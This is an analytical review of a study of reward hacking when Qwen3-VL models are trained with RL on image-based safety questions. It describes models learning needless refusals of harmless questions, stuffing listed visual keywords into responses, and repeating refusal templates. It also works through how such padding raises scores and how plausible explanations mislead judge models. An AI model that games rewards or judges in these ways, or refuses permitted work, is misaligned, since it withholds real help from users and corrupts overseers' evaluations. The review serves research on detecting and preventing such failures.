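Yao and colleagues trained the same models on the same questions using different rewards. All but one of these rewards search the response for expected words. Most of the questions concern safety. The model receives an image and a question, and should refuse only if an answer could help someone cause harm.

The test used Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters. Supervised training on 2,439 examples, nearly nine in ten of them harmless, produced a baseline of each size. GRPO then trained these baselines on 649 questions, 415 harmless and 234 risky. Another model, Qwen3.5-397B, had labelled each question's risk and written a reference response.

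### Three rewards for the same questions

The outcome-only reward depends on the risk label and on whether the response contains a refusal phrase such as "I cannot". Answering a harmless question earns 1.5 points, and refusing it loses 1.5. Refusing a risky question earns 3 points, and answering it loses 3. A second version of the data adds ambiguous questions, for which refusing earns 2 points and answering earns 0.5. The reward also adds 0.1 for any response longer than five words, subtracts 0.01 for every word, and penalises heavy repetition.

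| Response | Harmless question | Ambiguous question | Risky question |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct answer of 100 words | 0.60 | −0.40 | −3.90 |
| "This is a picture of something." | 1.54 | 0.54 | −2.96 |
| "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request." | −1.48 | 2.02 | 3.02 |

For a harmless question, a six-word sentence with no information earns more than a full correct answer, because the reward doesn't depend on what the answer says. For an ambiguous question, a refusal earns the most, although the reference response answers the question and adds a short safety note.

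Refusing a harmless question earns the least, but the policy doesn't receive the risk label. Yao and colleagues deliberately made the reward lopsided. Apart from length, refusing earns 6 points more than answering if the question is risky and 3 points less if it is harmless. Refusing therefore has the higher expected reward whenever the policy's estimated chance of risk is above one in three. In the training data, 36% of the questions are risky, so a policy that couldn't tell them apart would earn more by refusing everything.

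The answer-aware reward halves the weight of a similar set of scores for answering and refusing, and adds

$$3\sqrt{c}$$

where $c$ is the share of the reference response's words that appear in the policy's response. A response with a quarter of those words earns 1.5 points. This reward also makes answering an ambiguous question worth more than refusing it.

The third reward adds visual evidence. Qwen3.5-397B listed what was visible in each training image, with 19 entries on average. To the answer-aware reward, this version adds

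$$0.75\sqrt{e} - 1.6\,u$$

where $e$ is the share of the listed items that the response mentions, and $u$ is the share of its content words that appear neither in the list nor in the reference. The second term is meant to penalise hallucination.

Suppose a response has ten content words. Six come from the reference, four are unsupported, and none of the ten is on an image list of 20 items. The evidence terms total −0.64. If the policy appends ten words from the list, the bonus is 0.53 and the penalty falls to 0.32, because the four unsupported words are now a smaller share of the text. The reward rises by 0.75 after the deduction for length. The response still contains all its unsupported words, and the reward doesn't depend on whether the added words form a true statement. "The sofa is red" would count toward the bonus if "sofa" and "red" were both on the list, even if the red object was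 a cup.

### Refusals, inserted details and templates

Yao and colleagues group the exploits into three kinds. In decision hacking, the policy refuses harmless questions. In evidence hacking, it inserts visual details to collect a bonus, as in the example above. In reward-form hacking, it repeats a template regardless of the question.

The researchers provoked the last of these with a fourth reward, which gives 5 points for the exact refusal sentence in the table. Other responses containing "sorry" or "cannot" get 1 point, all remaining responses lose 1, and long responses lose more. This reward ignores both the image and the risk label, and they used it only to compare training algorithms.

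### The Newly Rewarded Failure Rate

The oracle is Qwen3-VL-235B, a much larger model of the same family. It is given the image, question, risk label, reference and trained model's response, and classifies whether the response is hacking. Its instructions list as hacking needless refusals, generic or irrelevant answers, short template refusals, unhelpful caution, and responses that seem written to look safe instead of being correct. The Reward Hacking Rate is the share of responses it classifies as hacking.

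A high rate could mean only that the baseline already failed often. The researchers therefore also compute the Newly Rewarded Failure Rate (NRFR), which covers only the questions on which the trained model's response earns a higher reward than the baseline's:

$$\text{NRFR} = \frac{\text{responses with a higher reward than the baseline's that are hacking}}{\text{all responses with a higher reward than the baseline's}}$$

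Here is an invented example with ten ambiguous questions and the outcome-only reward.

| Questions | Baseline | Trained model | Reward rises | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Answers | Refuses needlessly | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | Refuses needlessly, at length | Refuses needlessly, in one sentence | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Answers at length | Gives a good shorter answer | Yes | No |
| 1 | Refuses needlessly | Gives the same refusal | No | Yes |
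| 3 | Answers | Gives the same answer | No | No |

Five of the ten responses show reward hacking, so the Reward Hacking Rate is 50%. The reward rises for six questions, and four of the responses to them show hacking, so the NRFR is 67%. Hacking is more common where the reward rises than overall.

Yao and colleagues take an NRFR above the Reward Hacking Rate as proof that reinforcement learning creates failures, but the NRFR can also count failures that the baseline already had. In the example, the baseline also refused one of the four failed questions, and the reward rose only because the new refusal is shorter. The NRFR therefore shows where the reward gains are concentrated, but not how many failures are new. The baseline's own hacking rate would help settle this, but the paper doesn't give it. The paper's chart comparing the two rates covers only the outcome-only and answer-aware rewards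 at 2B and 32B, all settings where the NRFR is higher.

Two other measures compare the baseline and the trained model more directly. The oracle scores each model's response from 0 to 10, and the researchers report the average change in score and the share of questions on which the trained model scored lower.

### Hacking rates on clear and ambiguous questions

These are the hacking rates on 320 test questions with clear labels.

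| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| Answer-aware | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| Answer-aware, plus keyword-checked visual evidence | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

With the outcome-only reward, the average score fell by 0.98 points at 2B and 0.64 at 32B, and the largest model did worse than its baseline on 54.9% of the questions. If the oracle is broadly accurate, this is reward hacking in the strict sense. These results are also much better evidence of new failures than the NRFR.

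The answer-aware reward raised the average score at every model size, by 0.01 to 0.48 points. But responses got worse on 26.4% of the questions at 32B and on 35% to 42% at the smaller sizes.

At 2B and 4B, the hacking rates for these two rewards differ by about 17 points, which is far too large to be sampling error in the test questions. But the difference may not all come from better answers. The answer-aware reward favours wording that resembles the references, and the oracle reads a reference by the same writer before it judges each response. The oracle could therefore judge a policy more favourably just because the policy has learned that writer's style.

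Adding ambiguous questions to both the training and the test data raised the hacking rates. At 2B, the rate rose from 42.6% to 48.1% with the outcome-only reward, from 25.5% to 30.6% with the answer-aware reward, and from 27.7% to 36.7% with keyword evidence. Yao and colleagues blame the design of the rewards, not the difficulty of the questions. Their explanation makes sense for the outcome-only reward, which gives a higher score for refusing an ambiguous question. But the answer-aware reward gives a higher score for answering one, and its rate rose almost as much at 2B, so difficulty probably plays a part too. At 4B, the rate rose 6.1 points with the outcome-only reward and 3.3 points with the answer-aware reward, which fits their explanation better.

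### Does the verifier's reliability decide the outcome?

The paper concludes that visual evidence helps if the verifier is reliable and does harm otherwise. Evidence checked by keywords raised the hacking rate on safety questions at every model size. For chart questions, the researchers had a vision-language model judge whether each response was grounded in the image and add or subtract up to 1 point. The hacking rate on those questions fell from 10.0% to 8.5%.

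This comparison changes the task along with the verifier. Charts have short, definite answers, and a policy gains little by refusing a question about one. Visual evidence might reduce hacking on charts however the verifier checks it. Separating the two explanations would require using both verifiers on the same questions, and the paper reports no such run.

The differences are also small. On the safety questions, keyword evidence added 2.2 to 3.4 points, or 7 to 11 questions out of 320, which could easily be chance for any one model. The change is in the same direction at all four model sizes, and at 2B it is larger with ambiguous questions (6.1 points). Keyword evidence fairly clearly didn't help, and it probably did harm, though that is less certain.

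Keyword stuffing is a plausible reason for the harm, given the formula. But the oracle's list of failures doesn't include invented or irrelevant visual details, and the paper doesn't report how many details the policies inserted. Keyword matching also wasn't always harmful, since the answer-aware reward matches words too and had much lower hacking rates than the outcome-only reward. We can't attribute that improvement to the matching alone, because the scores for refusing and answering also changed.

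### One model as trainer and examiner

On charts, Qwen3-VL-235B supplied the grounding reward and also served as the oracle, so the final evaluation would pass any false descriptions that the reward had encouraged. The oracle was kept out of training only for the safety questions, although an appendix says it was never used during training.

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) shows how much a judge related to one side of a comparison can distort the result. It compared a single image from a generator trained by reinforcement learning with the best of 16 from the untrained generator, as picked by a vision-language model. People rated the trained generator 5.5 percentage points higher on accuracy. The gap was about twice as large under a judge similar to the training reward, and there was no gap under a judge similar to the model that picked the images. Distortions of that size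 would hide an effect as small as the 1.5 points on charts.

Explanations can also sway vision-language judges. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 judges, which on average rejected 42.4% of wrong answers when they received only the answer and 29.7% when a plausible explanation was attached. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the rate fell from 43.8% to 26.0%. The experiment didn't include the 235B model, but it shows how a policy could win a judge's approval by writing a convincing explanation of a chart it had misread.

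Yao and colleagues report no human check of the oracle and no repeated runs. Repeated runs matter because whether a policy discovers an exploit can depend on chance. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) cite an experiment in which 5 of 10 runs against the same judge collapsed.

### A cleaner comparison of verifiers, in text

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, changed only the verifier and kept the questions and grading criteria fixed. Their policy, Qwen2.5-7B, answered medical and scientific questions without images. The verifier checked each answer against a list of criteria, and a panel of three models from different companies, none used in training, checked it again.

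Their exploitation rate is similar to the NRFR but uses a stricter definition of "new". It is the share of criteria rejected by the whole panel among those that the verifier credits now but didn't credit at the previous checkpoint.

| Training verifier | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weaker) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (stronger) | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

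This supports the claim that a better verifier reduces exploitation, though only for text. But the criteria were still incomplete. Even with the stronger verifier, judges who ignored the criteria preferred the model from before training, which covered fewer points but was more accurate and concise.

Average accuracy is also too coarse a measure of a verifier's reliability. Gupta and Joshi conclude that how often a verifier errs matters less than whether the policy can trigger those errors. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested a similar idea on mathematics problems without images. They taught a small policy to produce 14 known exploits at different rates, and measured how often each judge accepted each one. The product of the two rates predicted which exploit the policy would adopt first. For example, a phrase that appears in 2% of responses and is accepted 60%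 of the time earns 1.2 false rewards per 100 responses, while one that appears in 1% and is accepted 90% of the time earns 0.9.

In all 12 main runs with exploitation, the exploit with the highest product came first. Two of the judges had accuracies of 97.9% and 93.3%. The more accurate one was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, and the other in only one. By this reasoning, keyword-checked evidence should be easy to exploit, because vision-language models often name visible objects and the check accepts any mention of a listed one.

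### GRPO, RLOO and DAPO

Yao and colleagues also used the reward for a fixed refusal sentence to compare three algorithms, GRPO, RLOO and DAPO. RLOO compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses in its group and, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation. DAPO is the variant of GRPO that some of the image-dependence experiments used.

| Algorithm | Hacking rate, 2B to 8B |
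|---|---|
| GRPO | 48–53% |
| RLOO | 67–68% |
| DAPO | 67.2% at 2B, 48.5% at 4B, 45.5% at 8B |

They recommend GRPO when the reward may be faulty, and argue that its normalisation dilutes extreme rewards. Suppose one response in a group of eight contains the fixed sentence and earns 5, while the other seven earn −1. The first response's advantage is 6 under RLOO and 2.65 under GRPO, so GRPO does dilute the reward here. But if every reward were a tenth as large, the advantage would be 0.6 under RLOO and still 2.65 under GRPO. Which algorithm gives the response a larger advantage therefore depends partly on the scale of the reward.

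GRPO can amplify an exploit. In experiments by Lyu and colleagues, exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where few responses received any reward and a successful exploit had about 2.6 times the advantage it had on easy problems.

Leaving a response out of its own average has little effect. With eight responses, it multiplies each difference from the mean by 8/7. The guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the difference from GRPO as modest for reasonable group sizes. In the comparison by Yao and colleagues, RLOO also included the KL penalty in the reward, which is another possible cause of the gap.

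Learning speed is a simpler explanation. At 2B, RLOO reached a high reward fastest and GRPO slowest, and all the runs had the same number of passes through the data. GRPO may have hacked the reward less because it had learned less of everything the reward favoured. Comparing the models at equal reward would test this.

The paper's explanation for DAPO is also doubtful. It credits DAPO's separate upper and lower clipping limits, but the listed settings give a single clipping range of 0.2.

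Studies of text-only models give no consistent ranking of RL algorithms by how prone they are to reward hacking, and they don't support GRPO as the safe choice in general. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) found that hacking developed in much the same way under RLOO and GRPO. In *ProRetrieval* (2026), which trains a 4B model to write search programs, GRPO deteriorated during long training in a way that looked like reward hacking, while DAPO stayed stable. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that GRPO with a small KL penalty drifted towards very short answers, some without reasoning, and that DAPO reduced the problem.

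### Larger models and other models

In the safety experiments, larger models hacked less under all three rewards. With the outcome-only reward, most of the drop came between 2B and 8B, and going from 8B to 32B changed only about three answers out of 320. A larger model may be better at telling harmless questions from risky ones, and so have less reason to refuse when in doubt. It may also have started with fewer failures. The 2B baseline also differed in its supervised training, which used compressed 4-bit weights.

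The trend doesn't hold everywhere. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their medical experiment with the weaker verifier at 14B and 32B, and exploitation grew by about 25 points at every size. In the text-only experiments of *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), the hacking rate was higher at 14B (0.65) than at 7B (0.48). A more capable model may be better at both doing the task and finding an exploit, and which effect is larger probably depends on how hard the exploit is to find.

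No one appears to have repeated the safety experiments on another family of vision-language models. This gap is typical of the field, as 44 of the 46 studies that train a policy in Gupta and Joshi's review use a Qwen model.

The closest multimodal study, Xu's work on video, also uses Qwen3-VL. Xu varied when in training the penalty for ignoring shuffled frames started. The share of unchanged answers fell to 0.60 within 50 steps when the penalty started before the shortcut had spread, but stayed between 0.78 and 0.88 when it started afterwards. The timing of a check may therefore matter as well as its accuracy, though this penalty may also have encouraged wrong answers.
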